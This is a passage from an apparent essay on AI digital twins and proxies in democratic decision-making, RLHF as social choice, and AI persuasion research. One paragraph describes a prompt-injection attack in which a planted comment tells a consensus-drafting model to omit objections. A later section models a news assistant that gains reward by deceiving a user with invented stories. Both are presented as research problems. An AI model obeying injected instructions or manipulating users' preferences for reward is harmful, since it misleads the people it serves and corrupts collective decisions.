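A better experiment would vary information and incentives separately. Suppose 400 councillors in different cities are about to vote on a road charge, and researchers divide them at random into four equal groups. The researchers leave the first group alone. They give each councillor in the second group an accurate survey of their ward and promise never to publish it. They tell the third group that residents will receive a leaflet comparing each councillor's vote with the ward's opinion, but not what that opinion is. The fourth group gets the survey and is also told about the leaflet.

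Suppose 55 of the 100 councillors in the first group vote with their wards. If 70 in the second group do so, many councillors were willing to follow opinion but did not know what it was. If the second group stays at 55 and the fourth reaches 70, information helps only those who have a reason to use it, as Berliner would expect. If the third group also reaches 70, without any help from the researchers, councillors could always have found out what residents wanted, and had not done so because their incentives were weak.

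The researchers should ask councillors to estimate opinion in their wards before and after the experiment, to see whether those who changed their votes also changed their estimates. They should survey residents before the councillors start to campaign and again after the vote, because a councillor can also close the gap with her ward by persuading residents. They should also record who lobbied whom, since a private survey may change a councillor's vote when nobody else cares about the result, but not when the haulage company does.

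To learn whose opinions councillors act on, researchers need many decisions on which richer and poorer residents disagree, not just a single vote on a road charge. In Gilens's data, majorities of rich and middle-income people took opposite sides on only about one in ten policies. At that rate, researchers would have to follow about five hundred decisions to find fifty such disagreements.

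## How well can AI predict a citizen's political choices?

Politicians often misjudge what the public wants, and a computer model trained on citizens' own choices might do better. In a 2018 talk, César Hidalgo, a researcher at the Toulouse School of Economics, proposed that such models could also cast some votes for citizens, an idea he calls *augmented democracy*. Each citizen would train a software agent on her views, and it could then vote for her on far more questions than she has time to study.

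Parties offer voters bundles of policies, and Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo point out in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that this spares voters the work of judging each policy. If an AI agent did that work, the nurse could vote for the tram and against the road charge without having to find a party that agreed with her on both. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) similarly proposes that every citizen have an agent that votes on every bill, and that the citizen be able to step in at any time.

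Most versions of the idea work in four steps:

1. The citizen makes some choices, for example between pairs of proposals, or answers questions about herself.
2. Engineers give this information to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can *fine-tune* the model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it reproduces recorded choices, or put the information into a *prompt*, the text the model reads before it answers.
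3. The model predicts how she would answer questions that nobody has asked her. It is now her *digital twin*.
4. Somebody adds up the predictions for all citizens, by counting votes or by scoring each proposal.

If the prediction counts as her vote, or the model argues on her behalf, the twin has become an *AI proxy*.

### A test with Brazilian voters

Gudiño and his co-authors tried this with data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 67 proposals can form 2,211 pairs. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each, so the average participant judged only 1.5 per cent of the possible pairs.

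Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) fine-tuned language models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the choices of the other half. Their preprint gives the accuracy for individual choices as 69 to 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The published abstract omits this range, but the published text still includes the underlying results, which are 76.7 per cent for the best model, LLaMA-2, and between 69.3 and 70.4 per cent for the other three.

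The published version tests six models and compares them with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. All three exceptions involved liberals and proposals from Bolsonaro's programme. The rule cannot predict choices between two proposals from the same programme, which the models predicted correctly 65 to 77 per cent of the time.

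So the models learned something about these voters beyond which candidate they leaned towards. But the bundle rule is easy to beat, because it ignores how popular each proposal is. If Brazilians of all parties like subsidised pharmacies, a model that has learned only that fact will often predict their choices correctly. A tougher comparison would be a rule that always picks the proposal that won more often among the other participants.

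The models also had no data on the earlier choices of the people they were predicting, only facts such as age, sex, education, home town and political leaning. Two women who matched on all of these would get the same twin, even if one drove to work and the other cycled. The accuracy figures therefore show how predictable people of a certain type are, but much less about how accurately a twin could predict one person's choices if it had more information about that person.

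Every model was also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for participants with a college education than for those without, even when the researchers trained it on equal numbers from each group. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, and in some cases they chose the same proposal in both orders less than 70 per cent of the time.

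Predictions for the whole group were more useful. Gudiño and colleagues gave each proposal a *win rate*, the share of its pairings in which participants chose it. They tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 people. A sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people, from a model trained on those 13, raised the figure to roughly 75 per cent. The gain shrank as the sample grew. It was only 7 to 10 percentage points with a sample of 25 per cent, and in the preprint it disappeared once the sample reached 30 to 40 per cent of the group.

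*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, reprints this experiment with the same accuracy figures, so it does not show whether newer models predict individuals better. It also addresses two other problems, including how to represent a party whose members disagree. Gudiño-Rosero uses parliamentary records to build agents that each represent one Swiss lawmaker, has agents from the same party deliberate, and examines whether their joint statements cover a wider range of the party's views than its official communications do.

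The other problem is *prompt injection*, in which someone writes text to make a language model behave as they want. Suppose the city uses a model to draft a consensus statement from residents' comments. A tram company could submit a comment containing an instruction to leave out all objections to trams. Using data from a British deliberation in 2023, Gudiño-Rosero studies how the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric affect the success of such attacks, and tries to train models to resist them.

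### What to compare a prediction with

A twin's accuracy means little until we know how accurate predictions would be without it. If 90 per cent of residents want longer library hours, a program that answers "yes" for everyone is 90 per cent accurate without using any information about individual residents. Researchers should therefore compare a twin's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the most common answer.

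Many people answer the same question differently a few weeks later, so nobody should expect a digital twin to match every answer. Anyone testing a twin should therefore also measure how often people repeat their own earlier answers. Some researchers adjust for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by that rate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that did so. The first built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, and the twins scored 85 per cent on the adjusted measure. The second, which produced a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, reported 72 per cent accuracy, or 88 per cent after the adjustment, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time.

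The adjusted figures sound better than they are. Suppose 70 per cent of residents support a tram, and residents repeat their earlier answers 80 per cent of the time. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time, giving it an adjusted score of 87.5 per cent (70 divided by 80). That is about as high as the score for either set of twins, but the program uses no information about individuals.

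A person's agreement with herself is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. The nurse with six considerations against the road charge and four in favour would repeat her earlier answer only 52 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicted "no" would be right 60 per cent of the time, giving it an adjusted score of 115 per cent. The model does better than her own last answer because it predicts her usual leaning, whereas her last answer also depends on what she happened to be thinking about that day.

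### Five hundred answers about each person

Peng and his colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, which consisted of 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Each person had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices. The researchers put all of a person's answers into a prompt, asked the language model GPT-4.1 to respond as that person would, and compared its responses with the person's own. The studies covered 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

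They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
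|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate, within the margin of error, than 14 demographic facts did, but they did help the twins rank people. Suppose the nurse rates the road charge 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates it 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their earlier answers too, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the predictions now correctly place the neighbour above the nurse in support for the charge. However, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people, and the correlations were lower than average on political questions.

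The earlier interview study reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated this across all the questions that one person answered, which is an easier test. If a model predicts that everyone likes clean water and dislikes parking fines, its predictions will correlate well with almost anybody's answers, because most people do. A council counting votes on the road charge needs to know how residents differ on one question, which is what Peng and colleagues measured.

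The twins were also too similar to one another, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The Brazilian models were less accurate for centrists, so the political pattern may depend on the country or the method, but both studies found greater accuracy for more educated people. If twins voted on people's behalf, they might represent the hospital's cleaners less accurately than its consultants.

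Better language models may not solve this. Peng and his colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got the best overall results from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.23. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results do not set a permanent limit. Peng and his colleagues also built their twins from questionnaires that were mostly not about politics. Five hundred answers about local policy might help a model predict the nurse's view of the road charge more accurately.

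### An accurate model that reverses a majority

Even a far more accurate model could predict the wrong result in an election. Suppose 480 of a town's 1,000 voters favour a road charge and 520 oppose it. If a model mispredicts the votes of 5 per cent of the supporters and 20 per cent of the opponents, it will count 560 votes in favour and wrongly predict that the charge will pass.

| Actual view | Voters | Predicted in favour | Predicted against |
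|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 480 | 456 | 24 |
| Against | 520 | 104 | 416 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 440 |

The model correctly predicts the choices of 872 people, so it is 87 per cent accurate. But it predicts that 56 per cent favour the charge, so a council that relied on it would adopt a measure that most voters oppose.

This happens because the model misclassifies 104 opponents as supporters but only 24 supporters as opponents. In a close vote, whether the errors cancel out matters more than how many there are. A worse model that was only 75 per cent accurate, but erred equally often on both groups, would predict 49 per cent in favour and get the result right.

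Statisticians can correct the total if they know both error rates. If *p* is the predicted share in favour, *a* the error rate among supporters and *b* the error rate among opponents, the true share is (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). Here that is (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 48 per cent. But to learn the error rates, they have to ask a random sample of voters what they think. The rates may differ between policies, so they would need a new sample for each close vote, and could report that sample's answers instead of correcting the prediction.

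One-sided errors are common in practice. The average answer of Peng and his colleagues' twins differed significantly from the average human answer on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare, and more in favour of government regulation of fees in the marketplace. Twins with such leanings might well mistake more opponents of a road charge for supporters than the other way round. The researchers calculate that the twins' averages were typically about as far from the truth as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. This fits the Brazilian finding that predictions add most to a sample of about a dozen. A city that can afford to survey a few hundred residents would learn more from the survey than from the twins.

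### Proxies that join a discussion

Citizens might also want a proxy to argue for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested one part of this job by training language models to criticise draft consensus statements in people's place. Their data came from groups of three to five people in Britain who had discussed questions such as a wealth tax through an AI mediator. Each person wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

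They defined a proxy as representing somebody well if the group reaches a result worth as much to its members as the one they would have reached themselves. The proxy can therefore use different words from the person's if this changes nothing, but small differences count against it if they grow as the discussion continues.

When trained models stood in for participants and criticized the draft, the group's final statement scored about as well as it did with the real criticisms, even when models replaced everyone in the group. Untrained models did noticeably worse. The two trained models could still produce different criticisms for the same person. One participant accepted some kind of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller model generated a response for this participant saying that the draft captured the issue well, while the larger model's response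 included the worry about people leaving.

But another AI model did the scoring, by estimating how far each participant would agree with the statement, and Jarrett and colleagues say future work needs human judges. The test can also be too lenient on proxies for people with unusual views. When the researchers replaced one person's criticism with a model's version, the result changed little whichever model wrote it, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. If the nurse is the only person in her group who works nights, and the mediator would have ignored her anyway, a proxy that never mentioned night shifts would lead to the same statement and pass as a good representative. The researchers intend their proxies for trying out decision procedures before people use them, not for replacing people in real decisions.

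In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to rate three processes for dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person took part in all three. In one, they joined a text discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the direct discussion 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

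Anthis and colleagues say that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure is the most favourable of three and matches the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The reported effect sizes imply that the agents closed about 58 per cent of the satisfaction gap when participants compared the processes directly, and 40 per cent in ratings during the discussions.

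No other humans took part in the study, so "direct discussion" also meant talking to four AI agents that played invented people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried in the study. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants were judging how well the agents behaved, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could predict a view its owner had not mentioned.

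The same researchers ran 5,947 discussions among only AI agents to see what gave an agent influence. Agents moved the final budget closer to the wishes of the person they represented if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated the preferred budget in numbers or spoke later in each round. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least. Two residents with equal votes could therefore have agents with unequal influence because one of them had chosen a different company's model or told her agent to cooperate less.

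### How much to tell a proxy

A proxy can represent only what its owner tells it or what it can guess, and owners may have reasons to keep things back. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this with a mathematical model of two people. Each proxy starts with a guess about what a typical person wants. The more its owner reveals, the closer the proxy's position moves to hers:

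proxy's position = *w* × owner's preference + (1 − *w*) × typical preference

Here *w* runs from 0, if she reveals nothing, to 1, if she reveals everything. The group's decision is the average of the two proxies' positions. Revealing more takes more effort, and in the model, revealing everything would take infinite effort. Each person weighs this effort against how far the decision falls from what she wants, knowing that the other is doing the same.

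Suppose the proxies guess that a typical resident wants a £5 road charge, and suppose we use the cost function from Chen and colleagues' simulations.

| The two residents want | *w* for each | Proxies' positions | Decision | Decision without proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 and £8 | 0.67 | £7.00 and £7.00 | £7 | £8 |
| £8 and £2 | 0.89 | £7.67 and £2.33 | £5 | £5 |

The residents who agree get a worse result than those who disagree. Each relies on the other to explain their shared view, so both say too little and the charge ends up £1 below what they want. The residents who disagree explain themselves more fully, because each wants to stop the other from moving the charge away from their preferred amount, and their proxies' errors then cancel out.

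In a real city, people who share an unusual need could lose most from this. If every cleaner assumes that the others have told their agents about the first bus, all the agents may default to what a typical commuter wants. However, the model has only two people, one issue and a simple average, and nobody has checked its predictions against real users.

The model also leaves out lying. A resident who wants a charge of £8 could tell her proxy that she wants £12, to pull the average up. In the agent-only discussions that Anthis and his colleagues ran, agents told to exaggerate had more influence than agents that gave no numbers, but less than agents that gave honest ones. This is mildly reassuring, though those agents were working towards a draft that another AI wrote and revised. If a program averaged what the proxies asked for, as in the two-person model, exaggerating would bring the result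 closer to what the resident wants.

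## Training AI on many people's changing preferences

An AI proxy usually runs on a language model that its developer has trained on other people's preferences. When the nurse asks such a model about the road charge, its answer depends partly on those preferences and on how the developer combined them when they conflicted.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers train models this way because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write down rules for one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has three steps:

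1. People known as annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They do this for many pairs.
2. Engineers fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a numerical score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. It can also score answers that nobody has compared.
3. They adjust the language model until it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

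The second step normally relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is:

P(A over B) = e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(B)</sup>)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Engineers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

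The formula treats annotators as if they all used the same scale and differed only by chance. If 60 per cent pick A, the result is the same whether everyone found the choice close or two groups firmly disagreed.

### How one score settles a disagreement

Suppose five residents see three answers to the question "Should the city charge drivers?" and compare every pair. Answer A argues for the charge, B sets out both sides, and C declines to discuss it. The three residents who support the charge rank the answers A, B, C, and the two who oppose it rank them B, C, A.

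| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which puts B first. No set of scores with one score per answer can reproduce all three pairwise results. The best fit matches each answer's total number of wins by predicting that 58 per cent of residents would pick B over A, when only 40 per cent did.

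Ranking options by their total wins is called the Borda count. Under this rule, the tram beat the road charge even though a majority preferred the charge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a fitted reward ranks answers this way if the engineers draw pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited data and can give each answer any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

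The third step can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the language model was equally likely to give answers A and B before this training. In the idealised case, B then becomes e<sup>0.31*β*</sup> times as likely as A, where *β* measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If *β* is 1, B becomes 1.4 times as likely as A, and if *β* is 10, about twenty times as likely.

It isn't obvious that B should lose, since nobody ranks it last and a city might well want its chatbot to set out both sides. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrower majority supports, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

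The rule can also harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the training makes the chatbot mention them less. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20 per cent gain 50, users gain 9.2 points on average. But four in five comparisons still favour leaving the information out, because comparisons, like ballots, do not record how much each person cares. The researchers also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit.

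Annotators can also vote tactically, as in an election. If the three supporters of the charge falsely rank B last, A comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic labelling as a risk of this training, along with leaving majorities dissatisfied and erasing rare but important preferences.

Technical choices can change the winner even if everyone is honest. Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces Copeland's voting rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A now comes first. Adding paraphrases can also change the winner, even when developers keep the individual votes. If the language model had generated four versions of B that residents liked equally, and votes between those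 versions split evenly, A would have 15 wins and each version of B 14.5, although no resident's preferences had changed.

### Impossibility theorems and their limits

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues that no voting rule can solve this problem completely. The argument relies partly on Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The Borda count, for example, fails the condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

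He also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that no rule can at once handle every possible set of rankings, avoid choosing any option that everyone likes less than another, and let at least two people each decide something that concerns only them.

Suppose a chatbot can tell crude jokes to a teacher, to his friend or to neither. The teacher would prefer that nobody heard them, but would rather hear them himself than expose his friend to them. The friend would most like the teacher to hear them, because he would enjoy the teacher's embarrassment, but would rather hear them himself than have nobody hear them. If each decides whether he hears the jokes, the teacher refuses and the friend accepts. The chatbot therefore tells the friend, although both would have preferred it to tell the teacher.

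Mishra concludes that any model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This is too strong, because Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. The conflict over the jokes would disappear if each man cared only about what he heard himself. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly, because it is about rankings and reward models use continuous scores.

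Mishra's practical advice still holds despite these objections. He recommends that developers publish their voting rule and build models for particular groups instead of one model for everyone. The Borda and Copeland rules pick different answers based on the same five residents' preferences, so an outsider cannot check whether a developer treated the residents fairly without knowing which rule it used.

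Majority cycles may also be more common here than in elections. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that, for preferences in general, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Surveys of voters found very few cycles among parties, which most people could place on a left-right scale, but answers to an open-ended question may have no common scale.

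### Other ways to combine feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) names several alternatives, which would treat the five residents differently. It warns that some of the work connecting these alternatives to social choice exists only in preprints.

*Nash learning* searches, without using a single score, for a way of answering that annotators would prefer to any other at least half the time. Here that means always giving answer A. If the majorities form an evenly balanced cycle, as they did for the charge, the tram and the bypass, it gives each answer a third of the time. *MaxMin* methods train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst, and would probably choose B. A personalised model could give A to supporters of the charge and B to its opponents.

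Personalisation suits questions that affect only the person who asks. But the city cannot adopt the charge only for residents who favour it, so somebody still has to combine all residents' preferences. If the chatbot gives residents different accounts of the charge, they may also find it harder to debate it with one another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, to show where annotators disagree. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no label in the data to show which criterion had been used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly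 worse at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. Developers can use the method to detect disagreements, but they still have to decide what to do about them.

Whatever the rule, the comparisons have to come from people who represent the population. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats training as a form of democratic representation, in which a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues stands in for the whole population's opinions on everything. He calculates how many opinions are needed to ensure that decisions fit the population about as well as they fit the sample. Halving the tolerated error takes at least four times as many opinions, and a more flexible model needs more of them. Qiu compares such a model to a candidate who tailors their message to a few flagship issues, so that voters have to watch more debates to find out whether they really agree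 with the candidate. He also proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for cases where each issue has three or more options.

This calculation assumes that the sample is random. In 2023, Mishra reported that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because their labour was cheap. If a developer wants to represent the residents of a British city, hiring more annotators from the same countries would not make the sample representative.

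### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Most of these methods also assume that people's preferences stay the same while a system learns them and acts on them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how she scores what the system does. The system's actions can change this state, and therefore the scores.

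Suppose a news assistant chooses one story for the nurse each day for two days. It can show her either an accurate report about the road charge or an invented story about a council plot against drivers. At first she scores a report at 2 and a plot story at −3. One plot story convinces her, and from then on she scores plot stories at 8 and reports at −1.

| Preferences that score both days | Two reports | Two plot stories |
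|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 4 | −6 |
| Those she has on each day | 4 | 5 |
| Those she has at the end | 4 | 16 |

By her original preferences, the assistant should show her the reports. But if each day is judged by her preferences that day, the second plot story makes up for the first (−3 + 8 = 5), and the assistant gains by deceiving her. If only her final preferences count, it gains even more, and would gain even if it planned just one day ahead.

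Carroll and colleagues argue that content recommendation systems that learn from clicks come closest to the second row. Chatbots trained on human comparisons can come closest to the third, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Annotators can then prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information.

Using her original preferences also has problems. If the nurse already believed in the plot when engineers recorded her preferences, the assistant would keep showing her plot stories even if she later began to doubt the plot. The researchers also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served only his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

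Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. Although it discourages slow campaigns with delayed benefits, it can encourage clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but loses readers' trust over time.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. Three of them depend on how the person would have developed without the system or on one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct. Every standard either rewards some influence that people might object to or is too cautious. The most cautious lets the system act only if every self that the person could become would find the result at least as good as inaction. Suppose showing nothing scores 0. The nurse's present self rejects the plot stories, and the self who would believe in the plot rejects the reports, which she scores at −2 in total. The assistant therefore shows nothing, which lets a self that the nurse would become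 only through deception veto accurate news.

These examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also show that we can't identify manipulation from the scores alone. A child might score piano lessons at −3 in the first week and 8 a year later, and most people would think the teacher had helped her. Theorists who say that representatives shape citizens' preferences face the same difficulty when they try to condemn the mayor who used invented asthma figures.

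### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the most cautious standard would often recommend doing nothing. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this is not bad in itself. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals, her identity and her values.
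- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- The system should not add to factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second limit would not protect the nurse, because by the end she believes in the plot and is glad to have read about it. The third would slow down the stories about the plot, but it would equally restrict an accurate report that changed her mind in an afternoon. The fourth would protect her, because the plot is invented.

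Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure a change in preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. They note, for example, that the baseline for a tutoring program might be a human tutor instead of no teaching. These choices would settle most real disputes, so the proposal mainly clarifies what a developer or regulator would have to decide.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the use of preference rankings. A ranking records that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but it leaves out their reasons, so a reasoned dispute looks like a difference in taste. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, and help distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. A system with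 such a record could show that the nurse's new hostility to the charge depends on a plot that does not exist. The record would be closer to her judgment than to her preference. But the approach is still mostly theoretical, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a value.

### How much AI systems can change minds

The nurse's change of mind after one story is invented, but researchers have measured how far AI systems can shift real opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes. The researchers compared the changes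 in ratings with the changes after a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. As coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

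The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

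The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on a new decision about donating.

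The participants were paid to hold these conversations, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade them. The experiments therefore show that such systems can change people's political opinions, not how often ordinary chatbots do so. But they also show that the problem Carroll and colleagues describe is more than theoretical, because a system can change the opinions its developer might use to score it.

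They also show that it matters when a developer asks people about their preferences. A developer that asked straight after a persuasive conversation would train its next model on a shift of about 13 points, most of which would be gone within a year. It could wait several months and ask again, but by then the same people might have had hundreds more conversations with the system.

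## Does accurate prediction amount to representation?

Suppose the nurse's digital twin made no errors. It correctly predicts how she would vote on each bill in parliament and each motion in the city council if asked that day, and she lets it cast the votes. No existing system comes close, but imagining one sets the technical problems aside, so any remaining objection must be about representation itself. Gudiño-Rosero treats accuracy as a condition an agent must meet before it can extend a citizen's participation. The four accounts of representation differ on what else an agent would have to do.

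### Why citizens might want a proxy

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the case for proxies in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They argue that citizens elect representatives because not everyone can take part in every decision. Candidates take sides on a few big issues, and the winner has to guess what voters think about the rest, which a proxy that knew the nurse's views would not have to do.

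A proxy could also do more than vote yes or no. A popular proposal can fail in a referendum because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may then wait years to try again. Proxies could choose among many versions of a proposal at any time. In the most radical form of the idea that Schneier and Sanders describe, millions of proxies debate and vote in one huge legislature, and each consults its owner on the issues she cares about most.

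They also argue that equal access to proxies could give poorer citizens, who vote less often, a more equal say. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies the same idea to local hearings, which affect many people who have no time to attend. For example, proxies could attend every council meeting for the hospital's cleaners, who have never been to one.

### Which vote should it predict?

The nurse has six considerations against the road charge and four in favour, so a perfect prediction of her vote on Tuesday may be one she would reject on Wednesday. Her proxy could instead predict how she would vote after a week of reading about the charge, and the two predictions could differ even if both were perfect. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, hope that AI representatives will eventually predict what a person would choose if she were better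 informed.

A proxy acts as a delegate if it follows the nurse's present wishes, and more like a trustee if it follows the wishes she would have if she were better informed. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually score AI representatives against the preferences people express, which tests them only as delegates. To test them as trustees, researchers would have to pay a random sample of owners to do the week's reading and then ask how they would vote.

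Pitkin, Urbinati, Saward, Disch and Riker developed their theories with human politicians in mind, so what they imply about a proxy has to be inferred. If representation only means responding to citizens' wishes, the delegate proxy does almost everything a representative should. Pitkin's version implies a less favourable judgement because it requires some independence, and a proxy that only transmits the nurse's vote is more like a postal ballot. The trustee proxy has some independence, but under Pitkin's rule it would have to give the nurse good reasons whenever it went against her wishes.

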